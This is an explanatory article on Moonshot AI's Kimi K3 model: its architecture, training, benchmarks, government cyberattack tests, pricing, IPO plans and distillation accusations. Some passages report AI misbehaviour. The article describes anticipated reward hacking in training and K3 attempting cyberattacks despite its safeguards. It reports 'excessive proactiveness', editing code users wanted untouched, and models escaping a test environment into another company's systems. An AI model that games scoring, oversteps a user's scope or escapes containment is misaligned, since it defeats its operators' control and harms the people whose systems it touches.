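In a small example, each key has two numbers and each value has one, so the state is a column of two numbers. The key for "meeting" is (0.6, 0.8), and the state is (6, 8). Reading the state with that key gives 0.6×6 + 0.8×8 = 10, which stands for Tuesday. A new token has the same key and the value 20, which stands for Thursday, with α = (1, 0.5) and β = 1. Forgetting multiplies the state by α, giving (6, 4), which would return 6.8. Erasing and writing together add the key multiplied by the difference, 20 − 6.8 = 13.2. The state becomes (13.92, 14.56), which returns 20, so Thursday has replaced Tuesday. Plain linear attention would have returned 30, the sum of the two values.

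Separate rates let one row keep information for a whole document while another loses it within a few tokens. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025), the Moonshot paper that introduced KDA, tested this on artificial tasks that require a model to drop stored items at the right moment. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a detailed reading of K3's report and code, KDA matched or beat Gated DeltaNet at every length tested. On two of the three tasks, reversing a sequence and recalling the value paired with a key, KDA reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps.

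### Keeping some full attention

A state with 128 rows can hold at most 128 completely separate keys. Beyond that, keys overlap and their values mix, so KDA can't reliably retrieve an exact detail from far back in a text. K3 therefore uses full attention in every fourth layer and in the last layer. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), an independent paper, found the same arrangement in the published settings of K3 and of Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear model.

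These 24 layers store keys in compressed form, as K2's do, but they also have an output gate, which can reduce what an attention head contributes. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head must distribute its full weight even when nothing is relevant. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which is about an unrelated model despite the similar name, credits such a gate with easing this problem and improving training.

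For a text of one million tokens, the full-attention layers need a cache of about 28 gigabytes, and the KDA states add less than half a gigabyte. If all 93 layers used the same kind of full attention, the cache would take 107 gigabytes. The Llama stand-in from the Mooncake papers would need 328 gigabytes. KDA can shrink the cache by a factor of about 3.9 at most, because a quarter of the layers still store something for every token. Codepointer calculates that in conversations shorter than about 2,900 tokens, the mixed design needs more memory than full attention in every layer, because each conversation takes up a full-sized KDA state from the start.

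Moonshot had tested the mix on a model with 48 billion parameters. *Kimi Linear* reports that the mix outperformed full attention on both short and long text when both were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It also generated text 6.3 times as fast at a length of one million tokens, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* software page. The comparison was fair, but the model was only about a sixtieth of K3's size.

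There is less direct evidence for K3 itself. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it scored 91.2% when the software condensed old material after 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% when the model kept everything in its context window. K3 can clearly work with a very long context, but a version with full attention throughout might have done better, and testing that would require training K3 again.

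The full-attention layers also still use a lot of computing resources on long text. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that this is a problem for agents, because tools keep returning long outputs that the model has to process. It quotes Jianlin Su, a Moonshot researcher, as saying that the company kept these layers because it had not found a better design and didn't want to change too many things at once.

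A few months later, in K3.1 Pro, Moonshot kept the 69 KDA layers but replaced the other 24 with sparse attention, as the independent researcher Sebastian Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In this DeepSeek method, each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier tokens.

### Making KDA fast, and doing without positions

AI chips are fastest when they multiply whole matrices, but updating the state one token at a time involves little of that. Moonshot's software therefore processes tokens in groups of 16 and updates the state once per group. This requires dividing keys by the product of the forgetting rates so far. In Kimi Linear, those rates could fall almost to zero, and dividing by such small numbers can produce results too large for the chip's number format, so part of the calculation had to use a slower method.

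K3 keeps every rate above e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. Over 16 tokens, the product stays above e⁻⁸⁰, so the division enlarges a number by at most a factor of about 5.5 × 10³⁴, which the format can hold. This limit allowed Moonshot AI to drop the slower method. It probably harms the model's performance very little, since a row can still lose over 99% of its contents in a single step.

K3 also has no explicit position encoding, not even the relative kind used in Yang's Transformer-XL. The forgetting makes it unnecessary, because older tokens have been through more rounds of fading than recent ones, and the state therefore records their order. Raschka thinks K3 is the first leading model to omit position encoding throughout. Omitting it may also have made it easier to extend the context window, which Moonshot increased from 8,000 tokens to one million in four stages of training.

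### Attention Residuals

In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the input to layer l, and fₗ(xₗ) is what the layer adds. This lets information from early layers reach later ones, but every output has the same weight, so each layer's share shrinks as the total grows. Moonshot calls this problem dilution, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), an independent paper, uses the same term. Dilution gets worse in deeper models, and K3 has 32 more layers than K2.

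Attention Residuals, or AttnRes, replaces the fixed sum with a choice. If b₀, b₁ and so on are the results of earlier layers, the input to a layer is

x = Σᵢ αᵢbᵢ, where the weights α come from softmax(w·b₀, w·b₁, …)

Each layer learns its own list of numbers, w, which serves the same purpose as the query in ordinary attention. If three earlier results had scores of 2, 0 and 0, the layer would take 79% of its input from the first and 11% from each of the others. The scores depend on the earlier results, so these percentages differ from token to token.

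K3 groups its layers into seven blocks of 12 and one of 9, and keeps only the sum of each block's outputs, because keeping every layer's output would take a lot of memory and slow down communication between chips. A layer near the end can draw selectively on nine inputs: the original representation of the token, the sums of the seven finished blocks, and the running sum of its own block. It can't draw on a single earlier layer, because the outputs within each block are already added together.

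Guangyu Chen and 35 colleagues at Moonshot published the method in *Attention Residuals* in March 2026. They used it to train a 48-billion-parameter model with the Kimi Linear design on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it improved results on every task in their tests. According to the SemiAnalysis article, an ordinary model would need 1.25 times as much computation to match one with AttnRes. Raschka puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% when running the model, so most of the gain remains.

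Other developers have since tested AttnRes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a Russian and English model, reports tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. The loss fell by about 0.017, and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose by about 3 points. This is the best outside evidence that AttnRes works, though the models were far smaller than K3. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) criticises the original method for starting a new total at each block boundary, which discards the ordinary running sum. Its alternative keeps that sum and adds the weighted choice to it.

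### Room for 896 experts

Large models spread their experts over many chips, so a token's representation, which is a list of numbers, has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. The traffic depends on how many experts each token uses and the length of the list each expert receives.

Before sending a token to its chosen experts, K3 uses a matrix to compress the 7,168 numbers that represent the token into 3,584. The experts work on this shorter list, and another matrix expands their combined result back to 7,168 numbers. In each layer, K2 sent 7,168 numbers per token to each of 8 experts, and K3 sends 3,584 to each of 16, so both send 57,344 in total. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues suggest that this compression let Moonshot double the number of active experts without adding traffic.

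NVIDIA developed this method, called LatentMoE. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) compared an ordinary design that used 6 of 128 experts per token with a compressed one that used 22 of 512. The two designs needed about the same resources to run, and the compressed one was more accurate. *LatentMoE* (2026) gives a fuller account.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that the router uses the full, uncompressed list to pick experts, and that the shared experts process the full list too. Codepointer puts the compression before the router, which appears to be a mistake.

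Compression also makes it easier for numbers to get out of control. A token now passes through about four matrix multiplications in a row, and a small excess in one can become a very large one by the end. Inside each expert, the network also multiplies two lists together number by number, so 50 in both lists becomes 2,500. Moonshot's "Stable" LatentMoE rescales the experts' combined result before expanding it, and limits both lists with the function

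cap(x) = β·tanh(x/β)

This barely changes small numbers, while large ones level off at β. With β = 4, an input of 0.5 becomes 0.497, and an input of 40 becomes 4. Moonshot AI set β to 4 for one list and 25 for the other, so the product cannot exceed 100.

### Quantile Balancing

Without load balancing, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training and so receive still more tokens, while others are barely trained. Uneven loads also slow down training, because chips with less work have to wait for the busiest one.

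DeepSeek-V3 dealt with this by adding a number, called a bias, to each expert's score. After every batch, its training program lowered the biases of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones by the same small, fixed amount, however uneven the loads were. With hundreds of experts, small adjustments take too long to balance the loads, and large ones overshoot.

Quantile Balancing calculates the size of the change directly. Su had described the method in a blog post in February 2026. Suppose there are three tokens and three experts, each token goes to one expert, and all the biases start at 0. The router's scores are:

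| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Second-highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Token 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Token 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three tokens go to expert A, although an even split would give each expert one. The program then works out new biases:

1. For each token, it finds the highest score that was not good enough to be chosen. Here that is the second-highest score, in the last column.
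2. It subtracts this cutoff from each expert's score. Expert A's margins are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Expert B's are −0.2, 0 and −0.4, and expert C's are 0, −0.3 and 0.
3. Each expert should get one token, so the program takes its second-largest margin and reverses the sign. The biases are −0.3 for A, +0.2 for B and 0 for C.

With these biases, token 1 has scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 for experts A, B and C, so it stays with A. Token 2 has scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, so it moves to B. Token 3 has scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, so it moves to C. The old method, which changes biases by 0.01 at a time, would need 16 updates to spread these tokens evenly.

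The program applies the new biases to the next batch, which contains different tokens, so the balance is only approximate. The margins come from millions of tokens on many chips. To avoid gathering and sorting them all, each chip counts how many of its margins fall into each of a set of narrow ranges, and the program adds up the counts.

Another program, MoonEP, handles the unevenness that remains. When an expert has too many tokens, MoonEP copies it for that step to a chip with spare capacity and divides the tokens between the copies. Every chip gets exactly the same number of tokens, which Moonshot proved is always possible if each chip has enough spare room. This keeps chips from waiting for one another, whereas Quantile Balancing mainly makes sure that all the experts learn.

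### The optimizer and the image encoder

K3 uses Muon, the optimizer Moonshot adapted for K2, with one change. Muon evens out the strength of an update across all directions of a matrix, and K2's attention matrices combined many heads. For K3, Moonshot split these matrices by head and applied Muon to each head separately, so an unusually strong update in one head does not affect how much the others change. The company says this makes learning "more adaptive", but its launch post gives no separate figure for the benefit.

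Moonshot also trained a new image encoder, a network of 401 million parameters that turns pictures into input for the language model. Developers usually begin with an encoder that has already learned to match pictures with captions. When Moonshot did so, the gradient spiked frequently during training, a sign of instability. An encoder trained from scratch, as part of the same next-token prediction as the rest of the model, trained more steadily and did about as well on visual tests.

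### Nine teachers and one student

After pre-training, Moonshot trained K3 on examples of good answers. The company then used reinforcement learning to train nine versions, one for each combination of three kinds of task (general, agent and programming) and three effort levels (low, high and max). The effort level determines how much the model reasons before it answers.

According to Codepointer, Moonshot trained the levels by setting a token budget for every problem and giving a reward of −1 to any answer that exceeded it. Moonshot started with the largest budget, which produced the max version, and then reduced it to produce the others. Customers can therefore choose between a quick, cheap answer and a slow, careful one, whereas Toggle shortened K2 Thinking's answers in general.

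Moonshot then combined the nine versions into a single model by distillation. The student model does not copy texts that its teachers wrote. It writes its own answer, and the teacher for that kind of task and effort level rates every token in it. The reward for a token is

r = log(p_teacher / p_student)

where the two probabilities are those that the teacher and the student give the token. If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher would have given it 60%, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher 5%, the reward is about −2.3. Moonshot limits how large the reward can get in either direction.

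Because the teacher rates the student's own mistakes and whatever follows them, the student can learn what to do after a mistake, which it would never learn by only imitating good answers. The nine teachers were all Moonshot's own specialist models. Training them separately lets Moonshot adjust each one without harming the others, which is harder when a single model learns everything together, as K2 did.

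Moonshot ran the agent tasks in small virtual machines, each an isolated computer simulated in software, and created 51.2 million of them during training and testing. It had tried containers, a lighter kind of isolation, but agents that behaved aggressively crashed the underlying system. A virtual machine may spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model to write the next command, so Moonshot built software that saves a machine in 133 milliseconds and restarts it in 49. Waiting machines then use almost no resources.

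Moonshot also assumed that the model would exploit flaws in the scoring. A web project scored zero if it failed to build or only appeared to work. The scoring for tasks about speeding up code penalised tricks such as storing old results or calculating with less precision. Moonshot also varied the supporting software, using setups like those of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and its own Kimi Code, so that K3 would not depend on any one of them.

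### What "2.5 times" measures

Moonshot says K3 improved "overall scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times compared with K2. The company fitted curves showing how each design's loss on text outside the training set falls as computation increases. On those curves, K2's design needs about 2.5 times as much computation as K3's to reach the same loss.

This doesn't mean K3 was cheaper to train. Each token requires about 3.2 times as much computation as in K2. If K3 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was, it would have needed roughly 10²⁵ operations, compared with 3 × 10²⁴ for K2. A model of K3's size would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the 10²⁶ operations that Yang hoped for in 2024. The figure also doesn't measure the cost of running the model, which depends more on memory and the length of the text.

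Loss is also different from ability. In Moonshot's 2025 experiments with Muon on small models, 2.5 times as much computation lowered the loss by about 5%. An improvement of that size can matter a lot for some hard tasks, but the loss curves don't show which ones.

Finally, the 2.5 figure covers everything that changed, including the data. If AttnRes contributed a factor of 1.25 and the gains multiply, the other changes together contributed a factor of about 2. Some of that may come from better training text, which would have helped K2's design too. The figure is therefore good evidence that Moonshot got better at training models, but weaker evidence that any one part of the new architecture helped.

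### Where the parts came from

Raschka calls K3 "essentially a scaled-up production version" of Kimi Linear. That description fits the attention layers, but Moonshot did not add AttnRes to the Kimi Linear design until 2026, and many of the other parts came from elsewhere.

| Part of K3 | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| KDA and the mix with full attention | Moonshot's *Kimi Linear*, October 2025, based on DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet |
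| Compressed keys in the full-attention layers | DeepSeek-V2 |
| Attention Residuals | Moonshot, March 2026 |
| Shared experts alongside chosen ones | DeepSeek |
| Compressed input for experts | NVIDIA, December 2025 and January 2026 |
| Quantile Balancing | Jianlin Su of Moonshot, February 2026, improving on DeepSeek-V3's method |
| Muon | Keller Jordan and others, 2024, adapted by Moonshot in 2025 |
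| Limits on forgetting and inside the experts, Muon for each head | Presented by Moonshot with K3 |

Moonshot took most of K2's architecture from DeepSeek-V3. For K3, it replaced three-quarters of DeepSeek's attention layers with its own and changed how layers pass information to one another. It had tested its two biggest changes in a smaller model and published them months before the launch. Other companies have begun to borrow from Moonshot in turn. Raschka lists KDA among the components of GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from Tang Jie's company Zhipu.

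### An early K3 writes code for its developers

New kinds of attention need new kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on an AI chip. A kernel can give the right answer and still waste most of the chip's speed, and few engineers are good at writing fast ones. Moonshot AI says it designed K3 partly for this work, which involves repeatedly changing code and measuring the result. In its launch post, the company says that late in development an early version of K3 did "the majority of the team's kernel optimization works".

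Moonshot reports that, in a test that allowed up to 24 hours, the finished K3 reduced the running time of a kernel for AttnRes from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds, making it about 2.5 times as fast. It also cut the running time of a kernel for DeepSeek's sparse attention by 55%. These results make it believable that an earlier version was useful to the engineers.

It is less clear how much K3 contributed to its own creation. Moonshot doesn't say how it counted the work, how often engineers had to correct the code, or which of the kernels it used to train K3. Since the early version existed only late in the project, it can't have helped with much of the pre-training. Faster kernels also save time and money without changing what a model learns, and Moonshot's own researchers had published KDA and AttnRes before K3 came out.

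## The release of Kimi K3, its test results and what followed

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 through its chatbot, its desktop and programming tools, and its paid API for other companies' software. It published the weights on 27 July. Until then, the public could not download K3, so customers depended on Moonshot for access, much as users of Claude depend on Anthropic. The Chinese technology news site IT之家's report *月之暗面Kimi将以投前500亿美元估值洽谈IPO前最后一轮融资，有望最快6个月内赴港上市* (2026) dates the launch to the early hours of 17 July. It was still 16 July in Europe and America, which may be why accounts of the date differ.

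Requests grew so fast in the first 48 hours that on 19 July Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions, to protect the service for existing subscribers. A rush of new users had taken Kimi offline in March 2024. According to 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026), Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, wrote on 18 July, without giving figures, that annual recurring revenue from business customers had multiplied since the launch, with the largest one-day rise in the company's history.

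### What K3 costs

K3 is cheap compared with Anthropic's best model but expensive compared with competing Chinese models. The prices below come from *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026). Z.ai is the name that Tang Jie's company Zhipu uses abroad.

| Model | Price per million tokens of output |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | $4.40 |
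| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 |

Customers also pay for input, which adds up for agents because they send the growing record of a job back to the model at every step. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for new input but only $0.30 for input whose keys and values are already in its cache. Moonshot AI reports that over 90% of input in programming work comes from the cache. If a job sends 10 million tokens over many steps, 9 million of them cached, and the model writes 100,000 tokens, the customer pays $7.20. That is $2.70 for the cached input, $3.00 for the new input and $1.50 for the output. Without the cache, the same job would cost $31.50.

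A task can still be expensive at a low price per token if the model writes many tokens. At launch, K3 always reasoned at its maximum effort level, with lower levels to follow. If it wrote more than 3.3 times as many tokens as Fable 5 on the same task, its output would cost more.

### A licence with a royalty

Kimi K2's licence required very large products to display the model's name. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to the model as a service and makes more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot and share up to 30% of its K3 revenue.

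This is a sensible rule for Moonshot, which would otherwise pay to train the model and then compete with bigger companies running it on better chips. But it means K3 isn't open-source in the usual sense, because the definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, doesn't allow a licence to restrict particular kinds of business. "Open weights" is accurate, since anyone can still download K3, study it and train it further.

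The royalty also weakens one common explanation of why Chinese models are cheap. Gordon quotes Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the measurement company Larridin, as saying that the only costs that matter for a downloaded model are "GPUs and energy". A large company selling K3 now has to pay the royalty as well.

China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) describes Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about taking a share of the revenue from K3 on their cloud services. Smaller American companies started building on K3's weights within weeks. In August the legal software company Harvey and Fireworks AI introduced Tenet, a version of K3 trained further for legal work. In September Fireworks released its own model based on K3, Ember-1, and Cognition used K3 for its programming agent, Devin.

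### Moonshot's own tests

Moonshot ranked K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and ahead of the other models it tested. The clearest exception was a test of writing fast kernels for AI chips, in which K3 did about as well as Fable 5 and much better than Sol. Each model had up to 24 hours for four tasks. Gordon wrote on 17 July that K3 had "substantially outperformed" Sol, without mentioning that this was the result of a single test.

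Comparisons between models that work as agents also depend on the software that gives each model its instructions and tools. Moonshot's set-ups varied, and the company published them in some detail.

| Test | How K3 ran | How its rivals ran |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | In Moonshot's Kimi Code | Mostly scores from the official leaderboard |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a terminal) | In Kimi Code | The best score each had reached in any software |
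| SWE Marathon (long programming jobs) | In Anthropic's Claude Code | Claude models in Claude Code, Sol in OpenAI's Codex |
| PostTrainBench (training another model) | In Claude Code, on Nvidia H20 chips | Fable 5 and Sol on H20 chips, older rivals on faster H100s |
| Moonshot's own programming test | In both Kimi Code and Claude Code | Claude models in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex |

Some of these choices help K3 and others don't. K3 scored 67.3 on the DeepSWE leaderboard, where it ran in a simple standard program instead of Kimi Code. Using each rival's best Terminal-Bench result favored the rivals. The H20 is a slower chip for the Chinese market, so the models that used it had less computing power for the same job.

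Safeguards are the more serious problem. On 35% of the SWE Marathon tasks, Fable 5 hit a "fallback", which apparently means that another model took over, and Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. On Moonshot's own programming test, a tenth of the tasks set off Sol's cybersecurity filter. The results are a fair measure of what a customer would get, but they are less useful for judging the American models' underlying capability.

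Moonshot also published demonstrations of K3 working on long tasks. In one, K3 worked alone for 48 hours and designed a four-square-millimetre chip to run a tiny language model. The design produced more than 8,700 tokens a second, but only in simulation. In another, K3 reproduced known relations between the properties of neutron stars in about two hours. It checked more than 20 papers against one another, tried over 300 descriptions of how dense matter behaves and found inconsistencies in published formulas. Moonshot estimates that an experienced researcher would need one to two weeks to do the same work.

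The astrophysics example is the more convincing of the two because other scientists know what the answer should be. But Moonshot chose both examples and doesn't say how many similar attempts failed.

### Independent rankings

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into an index, gave K3 57 points. IT之家 reports that this put it third in the world, behind Fable 5 and Sol. This outside ranking matches Moonshot's own, which is good evidence that the company's general claim was honest.

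K3 did even better on Arena (formerly LMArena), which ranks models by users' votes. It scored 1,679 in the ranking for front-end code, which controls what users see in a website or app, and overtook Fable 5 for first place. In his 17 July article, Gordon treats an Arena result as ranking K3 the best model available, but votes on front-end code don't support such a broad conclusion. Voters may reward a page's attractive design and miss faults in its code.

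Arena's scores mean something only in comparison with one another. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of the votes is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of the time, so first and second place can be very close. Another independent test, of long office tasks, uses the same kind of score. K3 got 1,547, behind only Fable 5 and 732 points above K2.6, which Moonshot had released only three months earlier. By the formula, K3 should win about 98 or 99 of every 100 comparisons with K2.6.

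### Cybersecurity tests

On 23 July, four days before the weights came out, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published a joint assessment of K3's ability to attack computer systems. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an article on access to advanced AI, reports that K3 was the most capable open model the two bodies had compared, but was well behind the best closed ones.

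In one test, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers, with partial credit for progress. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open model. K3 never managed to run code of its own choice, the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases.

The other test was a 32-step task on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. Ten attempts is a small sample, so K3's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

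K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. Anyone who runs K3 on their own machines controls any outer safeguards. The practical gap between K3 and the closed models is therefore smaller for an attacker than the measured gap in ability.

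Moonshot's launch post contains no safety results of its own. This omission matters because the company cannot take back the model's weights, and it makes the government assessment especially important.

### The faults Moonshot listed

The launch post does list three weaknesses. One is simply that K3 was noticeably less pleasant to use than Fable 5 or Sol.

K3 also depends on a record of its earlier reasoning, because Moonshot trained it with all of that reasoning still in the context window. The quality of its work can become "highly unstable" if the supporting software discards the reasoning between steps, or if a user switches to K3 partway through a job that another model began. Developers who move an existing tool to K3 could easily make this mistake, as could outside testers, who might then underestimate the model.

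K3's most important fault is what Moonshot calls "excessive proactiveness". When K3 meets a small problem or an unclear request, it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. For example, a user who asks it to fix one failing test might find that it has also changed code they wanted left alone. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. The explanation is plausible, because a model that stops to ask about every doubt won't finish many such tasks.

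Moonshot recommends writing explicit limits into K3's instructions. These should make unwanted behaviour less likely, but they don't guarantee that it won't happen. A developer who doesn't want an agent to delete files can also run it under an account without permission to delete them.

Woodward and Rogoyski connect this fault with an incident at OpenAI the same month, when models with reduced safeguards got out of a test environment and into another company's systems. In both cases, they argue, a model pursues its goal in ways its operator didn't consider. The comparison helps explain why permissions matter, though Moonshot's warning doesn't describe anything so serious. Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that much of the near-term danger lies in how organisations deploy and contain models, which an organisation can improve without building its own model.

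### Was it a "DeepSeek moment"?

Shares in several technology companies fell sharply on Friday 17 July, the day after the launch.

| Company or index | Fall |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | Almost 30% |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | 9.0% |
| TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer | 7% |
| Meta | Over 2.4% |
| Nvidia | 1.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | 1.0% |

Gordon's figures for the American shares and the Nasdaq are from 2 p.m. in New York, before the market closed. TSMC fell even though it had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. Chip shares were already falling before Moonshot released K3, so the launch can't account for the whole decline.

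Z.ai's shares fell 40% over two days, a loss that is easier to connect with K3 because Z.ai competes directly with Moonshot. The shares had also become expensive, having risen more than 1,100% by mid-July. At their peak, investors valued Z.ai at over $127 billion, about 1,200 times its revenue for the previous year.

Commentators soon compared the launch with DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. The main argument for the comparison is that both releases were surprising. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come this close for at least another six months, and Elon Musk had suggested it would happen in the first quarter of 2027. Like R1, K3 came out despite American restrictions on chip sales to China.

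The financial comparison with R1 is much weaker. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in one day after R1's release in January 2025, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value. In an article of 26 July, Gordon gives almost the same dollar figure for K3, but a 1.2% fall could erase that much only from a company worth about $50 trillion. Gordon's figure is probably the one from January 2025, unless it covers a longer decline.

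R1 frightened investors because DeepSeek seemed to need very little computing power. They have less reason to think that about K3. It is nearly three times the size of K2, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, and the company ran short of capacity within three days. K3 also isn't especially cheap by Chinese standards. If many companies adopted it, they would need a lot of chips.

The phrase "DeepSeek moment" therefore accurately describes K3's effect on expectations about Chinese AI, but it is misleading about the cost of building the model. It was also becoming overused, as Nature had already used it in a headline about K2 a year earlier.

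American companies were already using Chinese models before the shares fell. In one week in July, Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that American firms bought through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Its customers are mostly developers who shop around, so Chinese models' share across American business was probably lower. In June, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had halved its AI spending by moving more work to Kimi and Z.ai's models.

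### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released an improved version, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) lists better programming, financial research and 3D design among the improvements, along with a deliberate limit on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The limit came three months after the British and American tests, in which K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. 晚点LatePost reported that social media posts in late July had described the upcoming K3.1 as a small update, meant mainly to make K3 faster and better at agent work.

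### From $35 billion to $50 billion

Yang said at the end of 2025 that he was in no hurry to take Moonshot public, according to LatePost. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* that by 19 July 2026 the company had told investors it could list in Hong Kong in as little as six months. LatePost connects the faster timetable with Moonshot's need for computing power. Unlike conventional software, which costs almost nothing to provide to an extra customer, K3 uses expensive chips for every additional request.

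Moonshot completed another private funding round at the end of July. 上海证券报's *Pre-IPO融资或提前完成 月之暗面加速冲击上市* (2026), citing people close to the deal, says the company raised more than $3.5 billion. Articles give its valuation as either $31.5 billion, which excludes the new investment, or $35 billion, which includes it. Moonshot closed the round early because investors offered much more than it had asked for, according to 观点网's *月之暗面秘密交表港交所启动IPO 投前估值500亿美元* (2026).

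Reports of Moonshot's confidential application to the Hong Kong stock exchange followed on 2 September, and the company declined to comment. It was negotiating a last private funding round that valued it at $50 billion before the new investment. By 6 October it had completed that round, according to the Bloomberg report summarised in 凤凰网科技's *月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市* (2026). It now planned to list in the first quarter of 2027 and raise up to $5 billion; a month earlier, China Money Network had reported a target of $3 billion. 金融界's *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？* (2026) names Bank of America as the overall coordinator, and China International Capital Corporation, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs as the sponsoring banks.

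The $50 billion price is hard to justify from the revenue figures available. It is roughly 167 times Moonshot's annual recurring revenue in June, which was about $300 million. K3 must have raised revenue since then, but the company has not published a newer total. Two listed competitors reported far more in August, with Zhipu at $1.6 billion and MiniMax at over $800 million.

LatePost points out that "ARR" can mean either recurring subscription revenue or all recent revenue, scaled up to a year, and that neither company has made clear which it uses. Zhipu's actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, about $140 million. Its August ARR figure implies revenue at more than five times that rate.

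Zhipu and MiniMax shares had also fallen a long way by October. 金融界 asks how long investors will keep paying a "scarcity premium", the extra they pay because so few companies of this kind are listed. Moonshot's listing would make such shares less scarce. The company has reportedly considered a second listing in Shanghai. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributes this to its need for cash and the queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong.

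Moonshot also had to move its ownership from the Cayman Islands to mainland China, because Chinese regulators wanted this done before a listing. 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report of 13 November, describes the move as still under way, although The Information had written in September as if it were complete. Moonshot planned to buy back early investors' shares in the Cayman company and have them put the money into its main Chinese business.

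That is awkward to arrange, because the investors joined at different prices and in different currencies. It should also reduce Yang's 51.8% holding in the main Chinese entity, since investors would then own part of that company directly.

The listing was still pending in early December. Kitson (2026) warned in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* that a Chinese data-security investigation of Moonshot and DeepSeek could change both the date and the amount raised.

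## The disputes over Claude's outputs and Nvidia chips

The Chinese data-security investigation that could delay Moonshot's listing began with an American accusation. Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Kimi, accused Moonshot in February 2026 and again in September of training its models on Claude's answers. In July the White House made a similar accusation and also said Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. If these accusations are true, part of Moonshot's progress depended on American models and chips that it had no permission to use.

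### What Anthropic says Moonshot did

Anthropic made the first accusation on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post about Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it said Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and an answer. TechInformed reported larger totals of 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 accounts, which cover all three companies.

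According to Anthropic, Moonshot wanted Claude's skill at using tools, programming, analysing data, operating a computer and interpreting images. Anthropic says Moonshot later also tried to obtain the reasoning Claude writes before it answers. It says it traced the accounts to Moonshot by matching data attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior staff.

Anthropic made a second, more serious accusation in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026. It attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, nearly seven times the February figure. It also said Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. According to Anthropic, Moonshot then saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models.

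Anthropic says that in one such episode, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. That number of accounts is for this episode alone, which makes up about 1.3% of the 23 million exchanges. Anthropic gives much less detail about the rest.

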